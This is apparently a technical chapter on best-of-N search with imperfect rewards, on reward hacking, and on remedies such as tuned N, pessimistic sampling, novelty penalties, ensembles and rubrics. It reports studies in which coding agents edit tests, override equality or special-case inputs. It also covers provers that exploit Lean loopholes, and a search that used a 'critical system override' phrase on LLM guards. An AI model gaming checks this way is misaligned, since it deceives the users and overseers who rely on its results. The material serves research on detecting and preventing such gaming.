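A hidden bug can do more harm than a correct program does good. Let a correct program be worth 1, let a wrong one cost $c$, and let the result be worth 0 if nothing passes. Returning a program that passes then pays off on average only if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

For $c = 4$ the threshold is 80%, so the user in the first example, with a limit of 75%, would do best not to sample at all.

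With a mixture of tasks, making a few attempts at each may help, while making many may do harm. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 80% of the model's programs correct and all the wrong ones caught by the tests. On the other half, 1% of the programs are correct and 3% are wrong but pass.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct program returned | Tasks with a wrong program returned | Average value per task at c = 4 |
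|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 1.5% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 2.9% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 54.2% | 12.6% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 62.3% | 36.9% | −0.85 |

Accuracy keeps rising with more attempts, but the user should stop after two. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, so most later passes come from hard tasks, where three out of four passes are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, with up to 200 attempts per task and several values of $c$. At $c = 4$, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. At lower values of $c$, which penalize errors less, the best number varied widely, because false positives built up quickly for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but slowly for Code Llama. They could not explain the difference.

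### Programs written to pass the tests

The wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues read had ordinary bugs, such as failing on an empty list. A coding agent that can see the tests may also write code whose only purpose is to pass them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by making the tests contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. A solution that follows the specification must fail, so every pass is a cheat. Each task had one version with a single expected value changed and another with an added test that contradicts an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. They were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop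 and explain if a test was wrong.

On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when the tests contained one changed value. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated in 54% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. Cheating was rarer on the short, single-file problems of LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated in 2.9% of cases with one changed value. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

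Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats into four kinds:

- *Editing the tests*, despite the instruction not to.
- *Changing what "equal" means.* The function returns a special object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.
- *Keeping a hidden record.* The function counts how often a program has called it and gives different answers to the same question, which can satisfy two contradictory tests.
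- *Special-casing.* The code recognises the test's input and returns the expected value.

When SWE-bench tasks had contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits, so it helped most with models like Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat with the other three methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

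Prompt wording had a large effect on some tasks. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand a faulty task to a human worked better there, cutting the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, though it helped much less with Opus 4.1.

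Retrying after failure makes cheating more common. On average across the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Resampling can have the same effect. If a model cannot solve a task honestly but passes the tests by cheating in 3% of attempts, sampling until the tests pass has a 78% chance of returning a cheat within 50 attempts.

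Best-of-N can keep the tests hidden from the base model because it needs only the test results. This prevents cheats that depend on reading or editing the tests, but it doesn't help catch ordinary mistakes that the tests miss.

### Cheating by newer models

Cheating rates among 2026 models vary widely, even between successive versions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) audited passing results on SWE-Bench Pro and counted how many involved a violation.

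| Model | Passing tasks in the comparison | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The Anthropic and OpenAI models were given different sets of tasks, so the table is better for comparing versions from one company than for comparing the companies. Code that breaks a rule may still work, so the violation rates are not false-positive rates. They also depend on the task. Fable 5, for example, had no violations in 295 passes on another benchmark, MCP Atlas.

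*CheatBench* (2026) tested agents in ten categories of task, including mathematical research and office work, and found that frontier models are still highly prone to cheating. The low figures for the newest models therefore do not show that the problem is over.

An agent's memories of past sessions can also affect its cheating. *The Memory Trap* (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on recent Claude models with and without memories of earlier, harmless sessions. With the memories, Opus 4.8's rate of editing tests rose from 21% to 68%, while Fable 5's rose only from 11% to 14%. A developer who measures cheating in a fresh session may therefore underestimate how much an agent cheats when it remembers past work.

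### Exploiting a numerical evaluator

Numerical evaluators can also be gamed, because a computer can check only finitely many points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, and a program checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $\cos(200\pi x)$ equals 1 at every point checked and −1 halfway between them. A search that rewards passing this check may find such a function.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, met this problem when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In the first one they tried, the goal was to find a function $f$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

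$$\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \frac{\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

The numerator measures how much $f$ overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, and the minimum picks the shift with the least overlap. Mathematicians had already proved that the result cannot exceed 0.411. The scoring program approximated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in this approximation to get impossibly high scores.

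Georgiev and colleagues suggest fixing this by allowing only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integrals are then finite sums, and the overlap changes linearly between shifts by whole steps, so a program can find the minimum by checking only those shifts. They did not try this fix on the same problem, but the same restriction worked on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the published bounds.

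A known upper limit made this exploit easy to notice. On an open problem, a false record may look like a discovery, so it is worth checking the best-scoring result more carefully. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues scored polynomials on a coarse grid during the search, then checked the results on a finer grid. In another, they compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

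Some of Georgiev and colleagues' evaluators also contained a language model. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that knew the answer. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but some questions made it repeat the formula in its reply. Soon the best programs were the ones that extracted the formula fastest. The researchers fixed this by limiting replies to "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes".

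A different problem arose in a logic puzzle where the player questions three guards, played by cheap language models, to learn which door hides $110. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should always win, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. After many rewordings, AlphaEvolve reached the full $110 by announcing a "critical system override" and ordering the guards to tell the truth. The program counted the winnings correctly, but the strategy exploited the language models playing the guards, much as blank answers exploit language-model judges.

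### Proofs that compile without proving the theorem

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee of any common reward, but that guarantee can be lost if an evaluation interprets their output incorrectly. Bodla and Yang (2026) give an example in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. Their tree search divides a problem into smaller goals and chooses which to pursue using two scores: a language model's rating of each goal and the share of proof attempts that compile in Lean. They tested it on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean.

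With the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 and 32 proof attempts per problem, tree search solved 26 of 659 problems and plain sampling solved 18. With 128 attempts, tree search solved 36 and plain sampling solved 22. An audit of every accepted proof rejected none, so these gains are real.

The same audit removed many proofs by another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Removed | Problems solved after the audit |
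|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The removed proofs depended on Lean's placeholder for unfinished work. Someone can write `sorry` in place of a step they haven't proved, and Lean will provisionally accept it using `sorryAx`, an axiom that can stand in for any proof. The evaluation therefore rejected any proof in which it detected `sorry`. But the `apply?` command, which searches Lean's library for a useful theorem, could under some conditions use the axiom without producing the usual `sorry` declaration. The proof then compiled and passed the check with a step missing.

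To find these cases, Bodla and Yang added a line to each accepted proof that makes Lean list the axioms the proof relies on, and removed any proof whose list included `sorryAx`. The audit doesn't depend on the particular trick used, so it can also catch others that rely on the same axiom.

They do not blame tree search for the false proofs, and the table supports them. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of the problems solved by tree search and 44% of those solved by plain sampling. Tree search found more proofs, both valid and false. But extra search can still be misleading. Quadrupling the attempts for plain sampling appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of them survived the audit.

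### Nine ways to cheat in Lean

During a reinforcement learning run, Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, noticed that their model's pass rate on training problems shot up around step 80. Their checks required the file to compile and the target theorem to keep its wording, but the model could change anything else. The team found nine kinds of cheat, which they illustrate with a problem about the divisors of $2025^n - 15^n$.

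| Cheat | How it works |
|---|---|
| Changing the theorem | Keep its name but replace the statement with a trivial one |
| Stopping early | Tell Lean to ignore the rest of the file, including the theorem |
| Adding an axiom | Assume something false, from which anything follows |
| Changing the syntax | Define new notation or commands that bypass the normal processing |
| Turning off safety checks | Mark the code as "unsafe" so that an argument can rely on its own conclusion |
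| Adding a global assumption | Declare a contradictory premise outside the theorem |
| Redefining a concept | Make the power function always return 0 |
| Replacing a built-in rule | Declare that every number divides every other |
| Changing a given value | Set 2025 to 15, so that the difference is always zero |

The last trick works because every positive whole number divides zero, which removes the difficulty of the problem. Lean then checks a valid proof of an altered theorem. An axiom audit would not detect this, since the proof needs no unusual axiom. The LongCat team instead wrote a program that converts the original problem and the submitted file into syntax trees and compares the trees to find forbidden changes.

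They then resumed training from step 80 with the stricter check and compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that pass | Model trained with the old checks | Model trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Compilation and unchanged theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Both, plus the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

After the repair, the model looked much worse by the old standard but produced far more valid proofs. This experiment involved training, whereas a search with fixed weights can use only the tricks its base model already produces. However, a base model trained in such a run would produce them often.

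These exploits use weaknesses in the software and files around Lean's kernel. A flaw in the kernel itself would be more serious, because a false theorem could then pass with its statement unchanged and only standard axioms listed. An evaluation can prevent most of the known exploits by controlling everything except the proof, as OpenFrontiers does.

Such controls do not help if the stored statement is wrong. The LongCat team found that some official benchmark statements did not match the intended problems, and replaced them with versions written by their own model. They combined the votes of two language models to judge whether a Lean statement matched the original wording, so this check depended on learned models even though the proof check was exact.

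### Which kind of reward is easier to repair?

A flaw in a checker is often easy to reproduce. Once someone finds an input that exposes it, a developer can usually fix the checker and rerun it on every stored output. For the function that should return positive numbers, one new test with a decimal fraction is enough to reject the faulty solution. Even an incomplete fix can help a lot. In the example with the 75% limit, new tests that reject nine in ten of the wrong programs that used to pass would raise the limit to 97%.

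The patch covers only the flaws it was written for, and a model may keep trying to exploit those flaws. After training with the stricter check, the LongCat team's model still produced 203 proofs out of 1,024 that passed the old checks but failed the new one.

A reward model's errors can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code, so developers usually retrain it on new examples, which may not cover the next output that a search finds. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another, as happened with some attempts to remove the preference for long answers. Retraining on empty openers nearly eliminated one judge's tendency to reward blank answers, but a one-line program can reject every blank answer.

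The guessing game had both kinds of flaw. Accepting only "yes" or "no" stopped the cheap model from revealing the formula, but the model still often gave wrong answers about complicated functions. Georgiev and colleagues thought fixing this would probably require a better model.

More tests or a learned reward model will not correct a wrong specification if they are based on it. Suppose a user wants a list sorted from newest to oldest, but the specification has the order reversed. Adding tests based on that specification will enforce the wrong order more strictly, and a reward model trained on comparisons that follow it will learn to score the wrong order higher. Someone has to notice the error in the specification.

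## Can search against a learned reward be made safer?

A developer who can't improve a reward model can still change how the search uses its scores. In the earlier example, good outputs make up 20% of what the base model produces and score 0.9, nearly all bad outputs score 0.3, and a misleading 0.1% of outputs score 1.0. Best-of-1,000 selects a good output only 37% of the time with these scores, even though good outputs outnumber misleading ones by 200 to one. Other selection rules do much better with the same scores.

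### Stopping at the right N

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer outputs. In this example, accuracy peaks at 97% with N = 24. To find that peak, a developer needs some outputs with known true rewards.

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best N from one such set instead of running a separate search for each N. It replaces every proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the base model's outputs, from 0 to 1, and uses the labels to estimate the true reward $r^*(u)$ at each percentile. Best-of-N returns percentile $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, so its average true reward is

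$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

This stops rising where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

In the example, $r^*(u)$ is 1 between the percentiles 0.799 and 0.999 and 0 elsewhere. The solution is 24.2, which HedgeTune rounds to 24.

The method assumes that the labelled outputs resemble those in later use and include the misleading ones. If the misleading outputs are all in the top 0.1%, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Accuracy would then seem to keep rising with N, and HedgeTune would select the largest search available. With 3,000 labels, the chance of missing them all falls to 5%. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the labels, but then that model's errors affect the choice of N.

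### Relying less on the top score

With soft best-of-N, the developer can keep a large N and tune β instead. Among 1,000 draws in the example, about 200 score 0.9, 799 score 0.3 and one scores 1.0. If a single good output has a weight of 1, then at β = 0.083 the top output has a weight of 3.3, the good outputs have a combined weight of about 200, and the 799 ordinary bad ones have a combined weight of only 0.6. The method therefore returns a good output about 98% of the time.

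That is slightly better than best-of-24, but it takes about 40 times as much computation. It works because the misleading outputs are rare and score only a little higher than the good ones. If the misleading outputs scored 2.0 instead of 1.0, even the best β would give only about 60% accuracy.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the rewards disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from N = 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models on the choices of a larger one, which they treated as the true reward. Tuned soft best-of-N again reached the peak true reward without declining at larger N. When a reward model always disagreed with the true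 reward, the best setting was to ignore the scores and return an ordinary sample.

HedgeTune can also set the average number of draws for Best-of-Poisson. In the example, the best average is about 26. This gives 96.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for best-of-24, so randomising N does not help find good outputs here.

A developer with labelled data can tune more than one parameter. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combined the scores of several models and used 200 labelled questions to choose a weight for each. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model answered 44% of questions correctly with a single sampled answer. Choosing among its answers with the weighted scores of four language models raised this to 66%, compared with 63% for the best version of best-of-N and 56% for equal weights. The tuning gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5, the strongest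 of the four, so much of the gain came from using a better model's scores. When Phi-3.5 generated the answers, tuning the weights did no better than best-of-N.

The weights can also be negative. Wang and colleagues tested an artificial reward model that often favoured wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. When the model did worse than guessing, the tuned weight became negative and accuracy improved. A reliably wrong reward model is therefore still informative, but labels are needed to show that it is wrong.

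### Limiting how far rare outputs can rise

InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm from Huang and colleagues, replaces the exponential factor in the tilted distribution with a linear one:

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

The cutoff $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below $c$ are never selected. For outputs that score above it, the base model's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to how far the score exceeds $c$.

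This distribution maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model:

$$\chi^2(p \,\|\, \pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in an output's probability far more than KL divergence does. In the example, returning only good outputs makes each of them 5 times as likely as before, which gives a KL divergence of 1.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 2. Returning only misleading outputs makes each of them 1,000 times as likely, which gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 500. The KL penalty is therefore about four times as large for the misleading outputs, while the chi-squared penalty is 250 times as large.

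The penalty limits the reward model's average error on steered outputs. If the average squared error on the base model's outputs is $\varepsilon^2$, the average absolute error on steered outputs is at most $\sqrt{(1 + 2\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}$.

The algorithm approximates the distribution by rejection sampling:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $c$ for which the average of $\max(0, (\hat r - c)/\beta)$ over these outputs is 1.
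3. Go through a set of N outputs in turn, accepting each with probability $(\hat r - c)/(r_{\max} - c)$, or zero if the output scores below $c$.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one extra draw if the algorithm accepts none.

In the example, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.40. The algorithm then never accepts an output that scores 0.3, has an 83% chance of accepting one that scores 0.9, and always accepts one that scores 1.0. The table shows the results when N is large enough to estimate the cutoff well.

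| β | Accuracy | Average draws until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 6 |
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 15 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 104 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 1,000 |

A larger N does not lower these accuracies, but a β that is too small selects the misleading outputs just as a large best-of-N search does. Huang and colleagues' guarantee has the same limits. For rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most

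$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

once N is large enough, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the target. This bound does not contain N, so extra draws cannot push the true reward below a fixed floor. It can still fall if it starts above the floor. The best β depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer normally doesn't know, so β also needs tuning.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models. The table shows the changes in accuracy relative to the base model, each with a margin of error of about one point.

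| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Only the first row has a clear difference. With the weakest reward model, the algorithm prevented the loss, but its accuracy was about the same as that of a single draw. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. Their theory predicts little advantage over a well-tuned best-of-N when answers are either right or wrong, and they expect more benefit on tasks such as judging whole proofs.

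Later methods aim for a better balance between avoiding reward hacking and benefiting from search. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-N that provably avoids reward hacking when the goal is to beat the base model's output as often as possible, but notes that it may be too conservative in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) chooses greedily when the distribution of reward scores has a light tail and cautiously when it has a heavy one.

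### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

InferenceTimePessimism treats two equally rare outputs with the same score alike, even if only one of the scores is reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead estimates how unfamiliar each output is and lowers its score accordingly.

Their method, called caution, uses the reward model's hidden state, a list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its score. The developers train a smaller network to predict this hidden state from the prompt and response, using ordinary responses from the base model. The smaller network learns to predict well for typical responses but tends to make larger errors on unusual ones. At generation time, the method picks the output with the highest value of

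$$\hat r(x,y) - w\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the actual hidden state, $P$ is the prediction, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor requires prompts but no true-reward labels.

The predictor has to be imperfect. In Yu and colleagues' tests, larger predictors reproduced the hidden states more accurately but gave worse selections, because they were also accurate on unusual responses. Predicting hidden states worked better than predicting the outputs of a random network, a standard technique for detecting novelty. At N = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81% with hidden states and 75% with the random network.

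They trained the predictor on GSM8K problems and tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500), and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The base model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama and the reward model was OASST. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
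| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the decline and raised the peak by 3 points. However, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward, worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. On those two, the reward model made results worse, and the combined score reduced the harm without removing it. A developer who finds that the penalty alone gives the best results should stop using the reward model for that task.

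In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty may have detected a response's unusual format and not its mistake. Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The response with the highest reward out of 1,000 calculated 50 pounds for Raymond instead of 200 and reached the wrong answer. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because it ignored the required answer format, which typical responses follow. The penalty could therefore have missed the same mistake in the usual format.

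Any penalty on unfamiliar outputs also carries some risk of marking down an excellent answer for being unusual. Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it rarely beats best-of-N with the best choice of N.

### Combining several reward models

A set of reward models, called an ensemble, can reveal uncertainty through disagreement. If five models trained on the same comparisons give an output very different scores, the comparisons probably did not settle how good it is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores:

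- *Mean:* the average score.
- *Worst case:* the lowest score.
- *Mean minus variance:* the average score, minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

The experiment used five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seeds, with a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for the true reward. Best-of-N ran up to N = 12,500. The two cautious rules for combining their scores showed no over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the training labels reversed. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation with those noisy labels, because one very high score can still raise the average. At the largest N, the ensembles achieved about 30% more true reward than a typical single model with clean labels, and up to 75% more with noisy ones.

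Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They tested two kinds of ensemble. In one, all five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for the final training. In the other, each started from a language model pretrained with its own seed, so the members differed more. They used best-of-N with each ensemble to choose summaries of Reddit posts. The ensemble with separate pretraining beat the base model's summary in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. These figures may be too high because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. A separate language-model judge also favoured the ensembles over single models.

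Combining scores by taking the lowest or the median also requires a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps the scores of each pair close to zero.

Ensembles of reward models failed most clearly in reinforcement learning, which moved much further from the base model than best-of-N did. When an ensemble rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about half. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded summary quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members scored these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles give useful estimates of uncertainty near their training examples, but further away their members can all extrapolate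 in the same wrong way.

Wang and colleagues derive a formula that shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose $m$ models each compare a right answer with a wrong one. Each model scores the right answer higher by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and the gaps of any two models have correlation η. If the gaps are jointly Gaussian, adding them up picks the right answer with probability

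$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1 + \eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The table uses σ = 1.

| Correlation between models | 1 model | 5 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 86% | 87% |

With a correlation of 0.8, any number of extra models adds less than 3 points. Five models with separate pretraining can help more than fifty that share the same pretraining, but they cost much more to train.

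### Calibrating process reward models

A search guided by a process reward model can also use an estimate of uncertainty to decide how much to draw. If each completion of a fragment is correct with probability $p$, the number of completions needed to include a correct one with probability $q$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that even strong process reward models often overestimate $p$, the chance of success, especially for weak base models and difficult problems. One reason is that $p$ depends on which base model will finish the solution, and the reward model does not have this information. If a reward model outputs 0.5 when the real probability is 0.1, the formula gives 5 as the number of completions needed for a 95% chance of success. Those 5 would include a correct one only 41% of the time, and reaching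 95% would take 29.

To correct this, Park and colleagues had the base model finish each fragment many times and measured how often it succeeded. They retrained the reward model's last layer to predict several quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile, for example, is a cautious estimate that the real rate should exceed about nine times in ten. Using such estimates to set the number of draws reduced computation while maintaining accuracy.

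The formula assumes that the method can recognise a correct completion once it has one, but calibration does not ensure this. If a correction turns every 0.9 into 0.6 and every 0.8 into 0.4, the scores are better calibrated but the same completion still ranks highest. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ranking does not require calibration. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) continues this work by estimating uncertainty differently, also to avoid wasted computation.

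Including uncertainty in the score can change which candidate the search selects. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats each process reward as a range of plausible values and adjusts it for uncertainty about both the reward model and the base model. It reports more accurate rewards and better search results on problems that combine images and text.

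### Two remedies applied to four answers

Suppose a user asks what happens to a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The base model writes four answers, and three reward models score them on a common scale. The table also gives the squared prediction error that caution uses to measure unfamiliarity.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No change", mostly headings | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
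| B: "No change", a long and confident list | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| C: "4% lower", in ordinary steps | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| D: "4% lower", with an original and very clear diagram | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Best-of-4 with the first model selects A, which is wrong. The remedies give these adjusted scores:

| Answer | Ensemble: mean minus half the variance | Caution: model 1's score minus unfamiliarity |
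|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 1.1 |
| B | **2.30** | 1.2 |
| C | 1.70 | **1.6** |
| D | 1.99 | 0.7 |

The ensemble rejects A because the models disagree about it, but it selects B, which is also wrong, because they all score confident lists highly. Caution selects C, which is right, though it passes over D, the clearest answer. If the penalty weight $w$ were below about 0.67 instead of 1, caution would still select A.

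Now suppose that B makes the same mistake in ordinary steps, so that its unfamiliarity is only 0.2, while its scores stay the same. Its adjusted score under Caution rises to 2.2, and both remedies select it. A filter on predicted safety failed in the same way when it missed robot actions that the simulator of Khattar and colleagues wrongly predicted to be safe.

With labels, the developer would see that the scores are misleading on questions like this one, and could then reduce N or stop using the scores. That would prevent the search from making the answers worse than ordinary draws, but it would not identify the right answer among the four. If a reward model gives "no change" and "4% lower" the same score and the same hidden state, a rule that uses only those numbers cannot choose between them better than chance. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.8 gives 0.96, which shows that "4% lower" is correct.

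## What can stand in for a check when none exists?

No calculation can settle whether an essay, a piece of advice or a research plan is good, but a program can often check parts of it. Developers have tried to make more of it checkable with checklists, reference answers, model-written tests and formal specifications.

### A 300-word summary

Suppose a user wants a report on free bus travel for students summarized in at most 300 words. According to the report, bus trips rose 12%, from 4.1 to 4.6 million, mostly because of a new route, and the free fares had little effect. A developer could split the request into five items.

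| Item | What decides it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 words | Program | Everything about the content |
| Every figure appears in the report | Program | Whether the summary uses the figure correctly |
| Every quotation matches the report word for word | Program | Whether the quotation misleads out of context |
| The main point is right | Judge | Whether the judge understood the report |
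| Nothing important is missing | Judge | Whether the judge and the user agree on what is important |

The base model writes three drafts. Draft A has 280 words and wrongly attributes the 12% rise to the free fares. Draft B gives the right explanation in 290 words and mentions "half a million" extra trips. Draft C is also right but has 320 words. Only A passes all three of the program's items. The program rejects B because "half a million" does not appear in the report, although subtracting 4.1 from 4.6 gives that figure.

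More draws will soon produce correct drafts that pass, but a judge still has to tell them from drafts like A. Suppose that 30% of the drafts that pass the program's items have the right main point, and that a language-model judge accepts 90% of these and 10% of the others. A user who redraws until a draft passes everything will get the right main point 79% of the time (0.27/(0.27 + 0.07)). Faulty tests impose the same kind of limit. Raising it requires a better judge or a base model that gets the main point right more often.

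### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of items like these, usually with a weight for each. In most systems, a language-model judge answers yes or no to every item, and a program computes

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The sum is exact, but each $s_i$ is a learned judgement unless a program can answer that item. The main experiments used rubric scores to train models, but a large best-of-N search could select the same flaws.

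The best evidence for rubrics comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using goals and rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. A language model graded each plan against its rubric. Because plans had grown much longer in early runs, the researchers also had a program subtract a full point from any plan longer than 750 words.

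Twenty-five experts then compared plans for 100 machine-learning goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. But they found the trained model's plan clearer in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36%. The learned grader's scores did not reflect this problem. Its scores for cost and effort kept improving during training, while a stronger model's scores for the same quality got worse. The two graders' overall scores diverged after about 120 steps, so Goel and colleagues gave the experts plans from the model at step 100, before over-optimisation set in.

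*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. Its independent measure was a panel of three frontier models, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, the share of items it newly marked as satisfied that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an item with several requirements when the answer met only some of them.

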